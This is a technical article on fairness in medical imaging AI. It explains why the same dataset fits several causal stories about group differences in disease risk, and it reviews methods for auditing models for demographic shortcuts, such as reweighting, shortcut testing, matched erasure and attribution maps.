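The recorded prevalence is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with the finding is sick are the odds before the scan times the likelihood ratio:

Group A: (1/4) × 4 = 1, a risk of 50%

Group B: (1/9) × 4 = 4/9, a risk of 31%

A model that can recognise the group will learn these two numbers. Whether 31% is right depends on how group B's patients came to be in the records.

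In story one, the disease really is rarer in group B. Of its 10,000 members, 1,000 are sick and 9,000 are healthy, and 40% of each reach the clinic, which gives the 400 sick and 3,600 healthy patients in the table. The right risk for any member of group B with the finding is 31%.

In story two, some of the sick are missing from the records. The disease is as common in group B as in group A, with 2,000 sick and 8,000 healthy members. Healthy members often come for check-ups through their employers, and 45% of them reach the clinic. Many sick members have lost their jobs and insurance, and only 20% of the sick reach the clinic. The sick are four-ninths as likely as the healthy to appear in the records, which again contain 400 sick and 3,600 healthy patients. In the whole of group B, 1,600 sick and 1,600 healthy people have the finding, so the correct risk for a member with the finding is 50%.

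Suppose doctors order a biopsy when the risk is above 40%. Using the model, they biopsy every group A patient with the finding and nobody from group B. This catches 80% of the sick in group A and none in group B, although the disease looks the same in both. If the disease is rarer in group B, the 40% rule requires this difference. If sick group B patients are instead missing from the data, the groups should be treated alike, and a screening programme that used the model would miss every sick member of group B.

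One repair is to require equal opportunity, which means the model must catch the same share of the sick in each group. In this example, the best way to meet the requirement is to order biopsies for everyone with the finding. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that ordinary training under this constraint can recover the best classifier for the true population when sick members of one group are under-represented, provided that the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large enough. But if the disease really is rarer in group B, the same repair sends people for biopsies at a risk of 31%, which is below the level the doctors chose.

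Under the missing-patients explanation, too, whether 31% is correct depends on where the model is used. If the same clinic keeps using it and people keep arriving in the same way, 31% is correct for the clinic's patients. It becomes wrong when the model moves to a screening programme, or when sick people gain better access to the clinic.

Fairness researchers have names for the assumptions behind such stories. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) use "what you see is what you get" for the view that the recorded data closely match the truth. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) precisely defines both this view and a rival, "we're all equal", in which groups do not differ in the trait that matters. In its example, police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, so arrest records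 exaggerate reoffending in that group, and usually nobody can measure the true rate. The truth may lie between the two views. If 15% of group B were sick, and sick members were 63% as likely as healthy ones to reach the clinic, the records would again be the same.

Wrong labels from missed diagnoses can also produce the same table, even if access to the clinic is not a problem. Suppose that 800 of the 4,000 group B patients at the clinic are sick, that doctors miss half of them whether or not they have the finding, and that only 12.5% of healthy members of group B have the finding. Then 400 sick patients have a correct diagnosis, and 320 of them have the finding. Of the 3,600 patients the doctors call healthy, 720 have the finding, of whom 320 are sick and 400 are healthy. These counts all match the table, but the true risk given the finding is 640 out of 1,040, or 62%.

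### The underdetermination argument

Jones and colleagues call the general lesson "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern the limits of any single optimisation method. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For any training dataset, there are opposing causal models that fit it equally well.
2. Those models call for different remedies, so a method or fairness measure that is appropriate under one is inappropriate under another.
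3. Therefore every remedy, and every measure used to judge it, assumes something about the causes of the data. It also assumes something about which causal paths a model ought to use.

Opposing models can fit the same data even when there are many patients and variables. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, construct two cases with continuous scores. In the first, the best score adds a person's financial record to a feature that only reveals the group, such as the language spoken at home, so people in one group need a better record to get the same score. In the second, the best score is the person's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repaying a loan. Scoring by language looks like profiling, while scoring by wealth does not naturally seem discriminatory. Yet in both cases the chance of repayment at a score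 of r is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), and the joint distribution of group, repayment and score is identical. Access to the features doesn't help much, because the data are compatible with wealth being the sum of the financial record and the feature that reveals the group, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what the features mean.

Checking more fairness criteria doesn't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair. The limit is easier to see in the clinic example, where every statistic an auditor could compute from the records has the same value in all the stories.

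The data can still rule out some causal models. If doctors missed half of the sick patients in group B, but the finding were equally common among healthy people in both groups, the recorded likelihood ratio in group B would be 3 instead of 4. Jones and colleagues accept that a standard toolbox may be possible in fields where datasets share a common structure and the sources of bias are clear, and that statistical tests may be enough there to choose among a small set of causes. They doubt that medical imaging is such a field, because scanners, patients and diagnostic habits vary so much.

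The premise that different kinds of difference need different remedies has good support. When the difference is legitimate, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training, sometimes with the group as an input to the model. For illegitimate prevalence differences, they suggest resampling, collecting more data, or removing group information from the representation. For illegitimate annotation differences, they suggest relabelling. They know of no general remedy for illegitimate presentation differences except collecting better data. Removing group information in the Alzheimer's example would make the model worse, because the model would have to ignore age. Jones and Glocker prove a result about when such removal can work, which depends on how the training and test data differ.

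The choice of fairness measure depends on the cause in a similar way. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take as their standard that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. They assume that the association between group and label is purely spurious, and find that the measure equivalent to this standard changes with the source of the association:

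- If the group affects only how accurately the label is recorded, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, the equivalent measure is demographic parity.
- If the group and the true label both affect who enters the data, as in the missing-patients story, it is equalized odds.
- If the group and the other inputs affect who enters, it is calibration.

But opposing models can still lead to the same action. A member of group B without the finding has a 3% risk in the rarer-disease story and a 6% risk in the missing-patients story, and neither risk leads to a biopsy. A remedy may also suit more than one cause. *Recovering from Biased Data* covers mislabelled patients as well as missing ones, and in the clinic example equal opportunity leads to the right biopsies under both the missing-patients and the missed-diagnoses stories. Choosing equal opportunity for this clinic therefore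 doesn't require a complete causal model, but it does assume that the disease is more common in group B than the records suggest.

### What can break the tie

The argument concerns a single dataset alone. Researchers can often learn more about where the data came from, or collect data that would look different depending on which story is true.

Data from other sites can help if the suspected cause varies between them. If a second clinic reaches sick and healthy members of group B equally well, it should find a prevalence of 10% in the rarer-disease story and 20% in the missing-patients story, as long as the populations are otherwise alike. A clinic with the same barriers as the first would produce the same figures. Comparing sites also introduces new ambiguities. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics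 can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and proposes a method for telling them apart, because recalibrating a model for a new prevalence works only if nothing else has changed.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients with recorded race from two hospitals. AUC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models when the hospitals were pooled, but in none when each hospital was analyzed separately. All 552 Hispanic patients came from one hospital and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

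The comparison isn't conclusive, because splitting the data left smaller groups. In one hospital, the median gap in AUC was 0.060, about the same as in the pooled data, but a gap had to exceed roughly 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance. The result for false positives is firmer. Within the hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 and 54 of the models, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 scans without the finding. The mix of hospitals can't explain those gaps, but they could come from a real difference in prevalence that the models detect, from labelling, or from differences in how patients present. Lotfinia and colleagues say their test does not identify the cause.

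Knowing how people entered a dataset can tell researchers more than extra records of the same kind. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) studies datasets that include only people who passed an earlier decision, such as approved borrowers. If an algorithm made that decision from recorded features, and the data include those features and each person's group, researchers can still estimate each person's risk correctly. If a human judge also relied on something unrecorded that affects the outcome, such as whether a defendant's family came to court, researchers can't do this, however large the dataset. Similarly, Pfohl and colleagues find that the best group-aware predictor remains correct for the full population if entry into the dataset depends only on the inputs and the group. This is not guaranteed if entry depends on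 both the illness and the group, as in the missing-patients story.

Information from outside the dataset can show which difference is spurious. If a health survey shows that 20% of group B's sick members and 45% of its healthy members reach the clinic, then the 400 sick patients represent 400/0.20 = 2,000 people, and the 3,600 healthy ones represent 3,600/0.45 = 8,000. The true prevalence is therefore 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%, and developers can use the survey's rates to reweight the training data.

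Relabelling can test the missed-diagnoses story. If that story is true, specialists who re-examine the 3,600 group B patients recorded as healthy should find 400 who are sick. They should find none if either of the other two stories is true. Relabelling cannot distinguish the rarer-disease story from the missing-patients story, because the labels are correct in both. It also requires a better standard than the original one, such as a biopsy or a consistent diagnostic policy, because specialists who share the first doctors' blind spots will repeat their mistakes. Castro and colleagues warn that relabelling can be tedious and time-consuming, but developers may need to relabel only a sample to find out whether there is a problem.

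Experiments give the most direct evidence. The clinic could choose 1,000 members of group B at random and examine all of them, whether or not they had sought care. It should find about 100 sick people if the disease is rarer in group B and about 200 if sick members have been missing from its data. Chance would rarely shift either figure by more than 25. Some people would decline, and if the sick declined more often, the count would again miss some of them, though fewer than before. To test for biased labelling, researchers could show doctors the same scans with different information about the patient's group, much as Sap and colleagues varied the instructions to people rating tweets.

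Often none of this is possible, because the dataset is old or nobody recorded how it was made. Developers can then calculate how much their conclusions depend on what they don't know. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides a general method. The user draws a causal graph and sets a limit on how severe the bias could be, and a program finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure among all causal models that fit the data. Of the 14 standard fairness datasets examined in the paper, 85% had selection bias and 69% had labels that were only a proxy for the outcome of interest. The bounds can be very wide. For one model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census income data, the worst case reached the largest possible violation when 5% of labels were allowed to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing.

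In the clinic example, let k be the chance that a sick member of group B reaches the clinic, divided by the chance for a healthy member. If the labels are correct and the finding doesn't affect who comes, the true odds of disease given the finding are (4/9)/k. The risk is 31% if k is 1 and 50% if k is 4/9. It crosses the doctors' 40% threshold at k = 2/3, so to decide about biopsies they need to know only whether the sick in group B are less than two-thirds as likely as the healthy to reach the clinic.

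## Tests for telling shortcuts from real differences

Developers often have only a trained model and the records used to build it, with no survey of who reached the clinic and no budget for relabelling. Researchers have designed several tests for this situation. Underdetermination still limits what any test of the records alone can show, but tests can rule out some explanations for a gap, and some can show whether a model depends on information about age or sex.

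### Comparing groups after weighting

One way to explain a gap is to make the groups alike in some respect and check whether the gap remains. Pfohl and colleagues do this with weights. The user picks a control variable V, which can be the inputs X, the label Y or the model's score R. Everyone in the test data, whatever their group, then gets a weight proportional to P(A=a | V), the chance that a person with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population has the same distribution of V as group a, and the last step is a subtraction:

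Tₐ = (performance in group a) − (performance in the weighted population)

The previous section described a risk factor that 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have, and a prediction rule that is right for 86% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. If the groups are equally large, the rule is right for 83% of everyone, so group 1 is three points below average. Group 1 makes up five in seven of the people with the risk factor and five in thirteen of those without it. If each person is weighted by the fraction that applies to them, half the weighted population has the risk factor, as in group 1, and the weighted accuracy is 80%, the same as group 1's. T is zero, so the risk factor explains the whole difference.

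If T is clearly different from zero, V does not explain the gap. When V is X and the model does not receive the group as an input, this tests whether Y ⊥ A | X, meaning that group membership gives no information about Y beyond what the inputs give. When V is the score, it tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census records, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether a low-income person had public health insurance. For insurance, giving the model each person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group, and matching on the inputs generally failed to explain the gaps. For income, the improvement was smaller and the inputs explained more. Some factor correlated with race or ethnicity but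 missing from the inputs apparently affects who has public insurance, though the test cannot identify it.

The weighting builds on a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted to know why a model performs worse in a new population than in the one it learned from. In their example, a model that predicts who has a job is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. They compare the two populations, P and Q, on a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both:

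s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let e_P(x) and e_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x in each population. The difference in overall error is then the sum of three terms:

(E_S[e_P] − E_P[e_P]) + E_S[e_Q − e_P] + (E_Q[e_Q] − E_S[e_Q])

The first and last terms measure the effect of a different mix of inputs, and the middle term measures that of a different relation between inputs and labels.

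The same calculation works for two groups of patients. Suppose that 80% of scans are clear and 20% faint in group P, while 20% are clear and 80% faint in group Q. The model is wrong on 5% of clear scans in both groups, but on 20% of faint scans in P and 30% in Q. Its overall error is 8% in P and 25% in Q, a gap of 17 points. The shared distribution is half clear and half faint, so the three terms are 4.5, 5 and 7.5 points. The first and third terms add up to 12 points, which arise because Q has more faint scans. The other 5 points arise because the model is wrong more often on Q's faint scans than on P's.

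Cai and colleagues link each term to a remedy. If the first term is large, reweighting the existing training data may be enough. If the middle term is large, the model may need new labelled data from the target population, or extra inputs that make the relation stable. If the last term is large, the model needs more examples of the inputs that were rare in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and last terms is partly arbitrary.

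None of this shows whether a difference is spurious. Faint scans might be more common in group Q because its members have denser tissue or because their clinic has an old scanner, and the 12 points would be the same in both cases. Matching on X also doesn't show whether a better model might narrow the gap. Under covariate shift, it fully explains the gap of any model that ignores the group, even a bad one.

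Developers learn almost nothing from matching on the whole input when the inputs are medical images. If a chest X-ray reveals the patient's sex, then P(A=female | X) is close to 1 for every woman and close to 0 for every man. The "weighted population" is then just the women, so T is close to zero whatever caused the gap. The later tests avoid this problem by matching patients on a few recorded facts or by changing the model.

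### Testing which links change between sites

Data from a second site can show which relations are stable. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines two models whose accuracy gaps between groups changed from one site to another. Its method starts from a causal graph and tests, for each variable U, whether P(U | direct causes of U) is the same at both sites. A classifier learns to predict the site from the direct causes of U, and its predictions supply weights that make the distributions of those causes match across the sites. A statistical test then compares the weighted averages of U. A significant difference suggests that the site affects U directly.

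Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on the American test data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

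In their graph, age and sex affect both the condition and the photographs, and the condition affects the photographs. All three parts differed between the sites:

- Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
- Among patients of matched age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency.
- The images differed even after matching on diagnosis, age and sex.

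Among women over 65 with one type of skin growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data. That difference probably comes from clinic routine, so a model should not depend on it. The differences in diagnosis are harder to judge because they could reflect disease, labelling, or who seeks care.

The second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues developed it on patients from a hospital's general units and tested it on patients from its cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The tests found that the two groups of patients differed in age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments.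 Schrouff and colleagues think the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs, explains most of these differences.

They also adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages. This cut the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 points to 0.8 but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. An adjustment that narrows the gap for one mix of patients can therefore widen it for another.

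When Schrouff and colleagues compared random halves of the same data, the test gave false alarms at close to the intended 5% rate. It also correctly identified a shift they had introduced on purpose. But a non-significant result does not show that a link is stable, because the target sample may be too small to reveal a change. The results also depend on the assumed graph, and nobody can test a variable the sites did not record. As with the two clinics in the previous section, the comparison will miss any barrier that both sites share.

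### Shortcut testing

The methods so far examine data and predictions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead intervened on the model. They trained many versions of a classifier that contained different amounts of information about age, and checked whether fairness changed with that amount.

Their main task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. To measure how much information about age the effusion model encoded, they froze its feature extractor and trained a simple age predictor on the features. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 years for a model built specifically to predict age. The effusion model had therefore learned some information about age, even though it wasn't trained to predict it.

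Brown and colleagues then trained the model to predict age alongside its original task. They scaled up the training signal from the age task to make the model represent age more strongly, and reversed it to make the model suppress age. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, 125 in total, and measured how steeply each model's true positive and false positive rates changed with the patient's age. If age information drives the unfairness, models that predict age more accurately should have less equal error rates, giving a negative correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness.

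They also checked the method by removing patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between people with and without effusion.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |
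| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The first three rows follow the expected order. Brown and colleagues also compared models that encoded similar amounts of information about age, with age-prediction errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in models trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on biased data. How much a model encodes about age therefore does not determine how unfair it is.

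The acne model, which classified skin photographs, was less sensitive for older patients. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main reason, and suggested that acne may look different in older people or that its labels may be less reliable. The evidence that the acne and effusion cases differ is weak, because the acne correlation is only slightly smaller than the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold.

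A deeper difficulty is the test's definition of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues redefine the term as an effect of the sensitive attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. But if a disease is more common at some ages, a model that uses age correctly will have unequal error rates, as the previous section showed. Making the model encode age more strongly could widen those differences even if the link between age and disease is real and lasting. Brown and colleagues accept that a shortcut, in their sense, can have a real biological cause. Their test shows whether a model's unequal error rates depend on age information, but someone still has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable.

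Later work used the idea on a larger scale. In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps on data like the training data, but that the improvement did not hold under distribution shift. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, gathered more than 20 shortcut detectors in one software package and compared 13 of them. Three flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Counting a shortcut only when at least 7 of 12 detectors flagged it removed these false alarms.

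On one set of chest X-rays, between six and eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut signal as any information about the group that remains in a model's features once the diagnosis is known. Differences in breast tissue meet this definition, even if the model uses them only to interpret a shadow correctly. Agreement among the detectors is therefore better evidence that a model's features contain information about sex than that the model misuses that information.

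### Matched erasure

Another common test removes information about age or sex from a model's features and measures how much worse its diagnoses become. Researchers often interpret a decline as evidence of a shortcut. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, points out that a decline can also occur when a disease changes the image in the same way as ageing. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing the signs of age also removes some signs of glaucoma. Sharma calls this an overlap and uses matched pairs of patients to distinguish it from a shortcut.

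The test works on foundation models, which are large models that turn images into features for many later tasks. It has five steps:

1. Record the model's features for every image, and train a simple classifier to detect the disease from them.
2. Subtract the average features of patients under 60 from the average for patients aged 60 or over. The result is the "age direction". Find the sex direction in the same way, remove both from everyone's features, retrain the classifier and measure the loss in AUC.
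3. Pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
4. Using only these pairs, train the classifier, erase the two directions and retrain it.
5. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the paired patients, rebuild the directions from the shuffled data and erase those instead. Subtract the average loss over 20 shuffles from the loss in step 4.

If a patient's features were (3, 4) and the age direction ran along the first axis, erasure would leave (0, 4). Real features have hundreds of dimensions or more, but erasure works the same way.

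A shortcut helps only if age or sex predicts the disease. Among the matched pairs they barely do, so erasing a shortcut should not reduce accuracy there. An overlap is part of how the disease looks, so erasing it should still reduce accuracy. Because removing any two directions can lower accuracy somewhat, the test also measures the loss from erasing shuffled directions. In one early layer of a chest X-ray model, erasure lowered AUC among the pairs by 0.023, but erasing shuffled directions lowered it by 0.024, so the drop is not evidence of a strong overlap. Sharma subtracts the shuffled loss to get the excess loss, then averages it over 20 repeats of the matching so that the result doesn't depend on one set of pairs.

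Sharma tested three models on each of four tasks, for 12 settings in all. Two tasks were to detect glaucoma in eye photographs, one using the ODIR-5K dataset (6,713 eyes) and the other using PAPILA (420 eyes). The other two were to detect effusion and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on chest X-rays.

| Task | AUC lost, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
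|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | up to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Erasure lowered AUC in all 12 settings. After matching, no excess loss was larger than 0.005, which Sharma takes as the smallest effect the test can detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses.

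In four settings (one model on ODIR-5K and all three on cardiomegaly), matching on age alone left an excess loss in at least 18 of the 20 matchings. Matching on sex as well removed the excess in all four and lost almost no pairs, so a smaller sample cannot explain the change. Pairs of the same age can still differ in sex, and if more of the sick patients are men, a classifier can still use sex to guess who is sick. An auditor who matched only on age might therefore have concluded that the disease resembles ageing.

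### What planted signals reveal about the test

A test that never finds an overlap might be unable to find one, so Sharma altered the data to create cases with known answers. In one case, he chose younger healthy patients for ODIR-5K, which widened the age gap between sick and healthy patients from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For one model, the loss among all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, while the excess after age matching only changed from 0.006 to 0.005. The matching had cancelled the extra link between age and disease, as intended.

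In another, he planted an overlap by shifting sick patients' features along the age direction, so that the disease made patients of any age "look older" to the model. On the chest X-rays, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations produced an excess loss of 0.010, and a shift of 0.5 produced 0.024. With the same model, the real cardiomegaly data produced an excess loss of 0.0002. An overlap of this kind and size would have been easy to see in the real data.

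The result for ODIR-5K is less secure. The smaller shift raised the loss among all patients from 0.022 to 0.081, but the excess was only 0.004, below the test's resolution. The larger shift raised the loss to 0.125 and the excess to 0.007. The test missed most of the planted signal because the classifier rebuilt it from other features that correlate with the erased ones. These shifts also lay exactly along the direction that the test erases, which is the easiest case to detect. When Sharma instead defined the disease by a patient's position along the age direction, the test detected no overlap. The excess can therefore be small even when the real overlap is considerable, as long as the classifier can recover the signal from other features.

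The resolution of 0.005 comes from false alarms, not from missed overlaps. Sharma planted diseases that depended on age only through a shortcut, and the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six attempts with one model and in none of six with another. The false excesses reached about 0.005. These checks used ODIR-5K, which has 316 pairs. PAPILA has only 79, too few to match on sex as well, and one model's excess there ranged from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.041 across the 20 matchings. The PAPILA data are therefore too imprecise to show effects as small as 0.005, but they do show that a loss of up to 0.09 largely disappears once age no longer predicts glaucoma.

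The classifiers did not depend on age alone. On the matched PAPILA eyes, they still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex predicted no better than chance. Cataract is a clearer example. In ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predict it with an AUC of 0.725, but the models still scored at least 0.955 on age-matched pairs. Sharma presents cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut. Yet erasure lowered AUC by about 0.01 before matching and by essentially nothing afterwards, the same pattern that counts as a shortcut for glaucoma. It would be more accurate to say the cataract models used age a little but performed almost as well without it.

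"Shortcut" here also covers differences that are not spurious. Matching removes any link between age and the diagnosis, whether it comes from biology or from how the dataset was assembled. Glaucoma becomes far more common with age, so a model that gives older people a higher risk for that reason would be using a real prevalence difference, which could well persist in the target setting. In PAPILA, though, the healthy people are younger than the patients by design. About 6% to 7% of the eyes of people under 60 have glaucoma, compared with 42% to 47% at age 70 and above. The rate in the older group is far higher than a screening programme would find, so a model that learned these rates would overestimate the risk for most older people. Sharma's test separates the use of age as a guide to prevalence from a resemblance between ageing and disease. To judge whether using age as a guide to prevalence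 is spurious, developers need to know how common the disease is at each age where they will use the model.

The matching also doesn't account for the hospital or the camera. If one clinic sees older patients and uses an older camera, the "age direction" will contain traces of that camera. Erasing that direction could remove a shortcut based on equipment, and matching on age could make the loss disappear, so the test would wrongly attribute the loss to age. A small review of PAPILA found possible signs of this problem. An eye doctor who didn't know the patients' ages or scores examined healthy eyes that one model had scored very high or very low for glaucoma. The high-scoring patients were 15 years older on average. The doctor's estimates of a main sign of glaucoma were similar in the two sets, but five of eight high-scoring images were of fair or poor quality, compared with none of nine low-scoring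 ones.

*DDxBasis* (2026) describes a test for whether a classifier relies on acquisition variables, which are differences in how an image was taken. One such variable for X-rays is the view, meaning whether the beam enters from the front or the back. The test computes AUC for sick patients from the view where a disease is rare against healthy patients from the view where it is common, and then does the reverse. If the classifier ignores the view, the two AUCs should be about the same. They differed by 0.225, far above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance.

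The difference for film rotation was 0.046, just below the limit. Rotated films have black corners, so the researchers filled in the corners to test whether the classifier was using them. The difference stayed about the same, at 0.051, which means it came from something else in those images. Changing one feature while keeping the anatomy fixed gives stronger evidence than matching, but researchers can't change a patient's age this way.

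### When further training strengthens a shortcut

Developers usually fine-tune a foundation model before using it, which means training part of it further on their own data. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound, a model for eye photographs, and repeated the audit, with three training runs for each dataset.

| Measure | PAPILA, before | PAPILA, after | ODIR-5K, before | ODIR-5K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
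| AUC | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
| Correlation between score and age in eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AUC lost when testing on age-matched eyes | 0.042 | 0.097 to 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy but made the scores depend much more on age. A developer who checked only the overall AUC would have missed this. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning made the model substantially more accurate, even among patients of the same age. ODIR-5K is larger and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made the difference.

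A good risk score should be higher for an older person whose diagnosis is still unknown, if the disease is more common at that age, so healthy older people will have higher scores than healthy younger ones. A real link between age and disease could therefore explain the correlation with age, although Sharma argues that it cannot, because none of these eyes has glaucoma. The PAPILA model's AUC on age-matched eyes, in the third row, fell from about 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.72 and 0.74 afterwards. This is better evidence that the model became worse at its task, because age cannot help it tell sick from healthy in that comparison.

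### Where a model looks

Attribution maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Inspecting them one by one is slow, and people often cannot recognise the features that reveal a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated method called OSCAR. It uses three models: the one under audit, one that predicts the sensitive attribute, and a reference model whose training data have similar label frequencies in both groups. OSCAR ranks the regions of the image by their importance to each model, then measures how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, controlling for the reference model's ranking.

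Achara and colleagues trained models on deliberately biased data. In one case, all but 50 of 10,000 faces belonged to blond women or men who were not blond. The agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 (the maximum is 1) across faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. As they added more of the rare combinations, the agreement fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. The information about sex in the features changed much less. A simple classifier could predict sex from the features of one biased face model with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of its balanced counterpart with an AUC of 0.972. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

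An average over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), therefore makes a separate map for each image and groups similar maps. Some groups had much higher error rates than others, which could help an auditor decide which images to inspect first. Covering the regions that the method linked to the task made the classifiers substantially worse, so the maps located information that the models used.

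Achara and colleagues caution that agreement with the attribute model does not prove there is a shortcut, partly because the balanced reference model may have shortcuts of its own. The maps also cannot show whether a model ought to use a region. A model that relies on breast tissue to detect fluid around the lungs may be using the patient's sex as a shortcut, or it may be correcting for the shadow that the tissue casts.

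## What the separation of groups inside a model reveals

Several tests in the previous section measured how much a model's features reveal about a patient's age or sex. A scan may reveal a patient's group without the model's representation encoding it, and the representation may encode the group without the last layer using it to make a prediction. Recent research suggests that the distance between two groups in a representation can predict whether changing their shares of the training data will affect accuracy.

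### Revealing, encoding and using

Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict self-reported race. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers could not find out how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image.

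The signal may not come entirely from the body. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the position in which a chest X-ray is taken contributes substantially to race detection. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) warns that differences in staining, scanning and the mix of cases could also reveal a patient's group in tissue images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models using heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions but predicted race poorly, and that their race predictions apparently relied on known confounders.

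Gichoya and colleagues worried that diagnostic models might use race, and wrote that the ability to predict it is "itself not the issue of importance". To investigate, they froze a disease model's features and trained a new last layer to predict race, much as Brown and colleagues later did with age. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such models risk using race in their diagnoses.

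Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this test cannot establish use. A model with two features shows why. Suppose patients are sick if the features add up to more than zero, and belong to group 1 if the first feature is larger than the second:

| Patient | Features | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
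| Sick, group 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Sick, group 0 | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy, group 1 | (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Healthy, group 0 | (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 |

A last layer that adds the features diagnoses everyone correctly, and its score doesn't depend on the group. The representation still encodes the group, because a new last layer that subtracts the features identifies everyone's group perfectly.

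Glocker and colleagues then applied the test to several networks, using CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC for recognising each racial group from the frozen features.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
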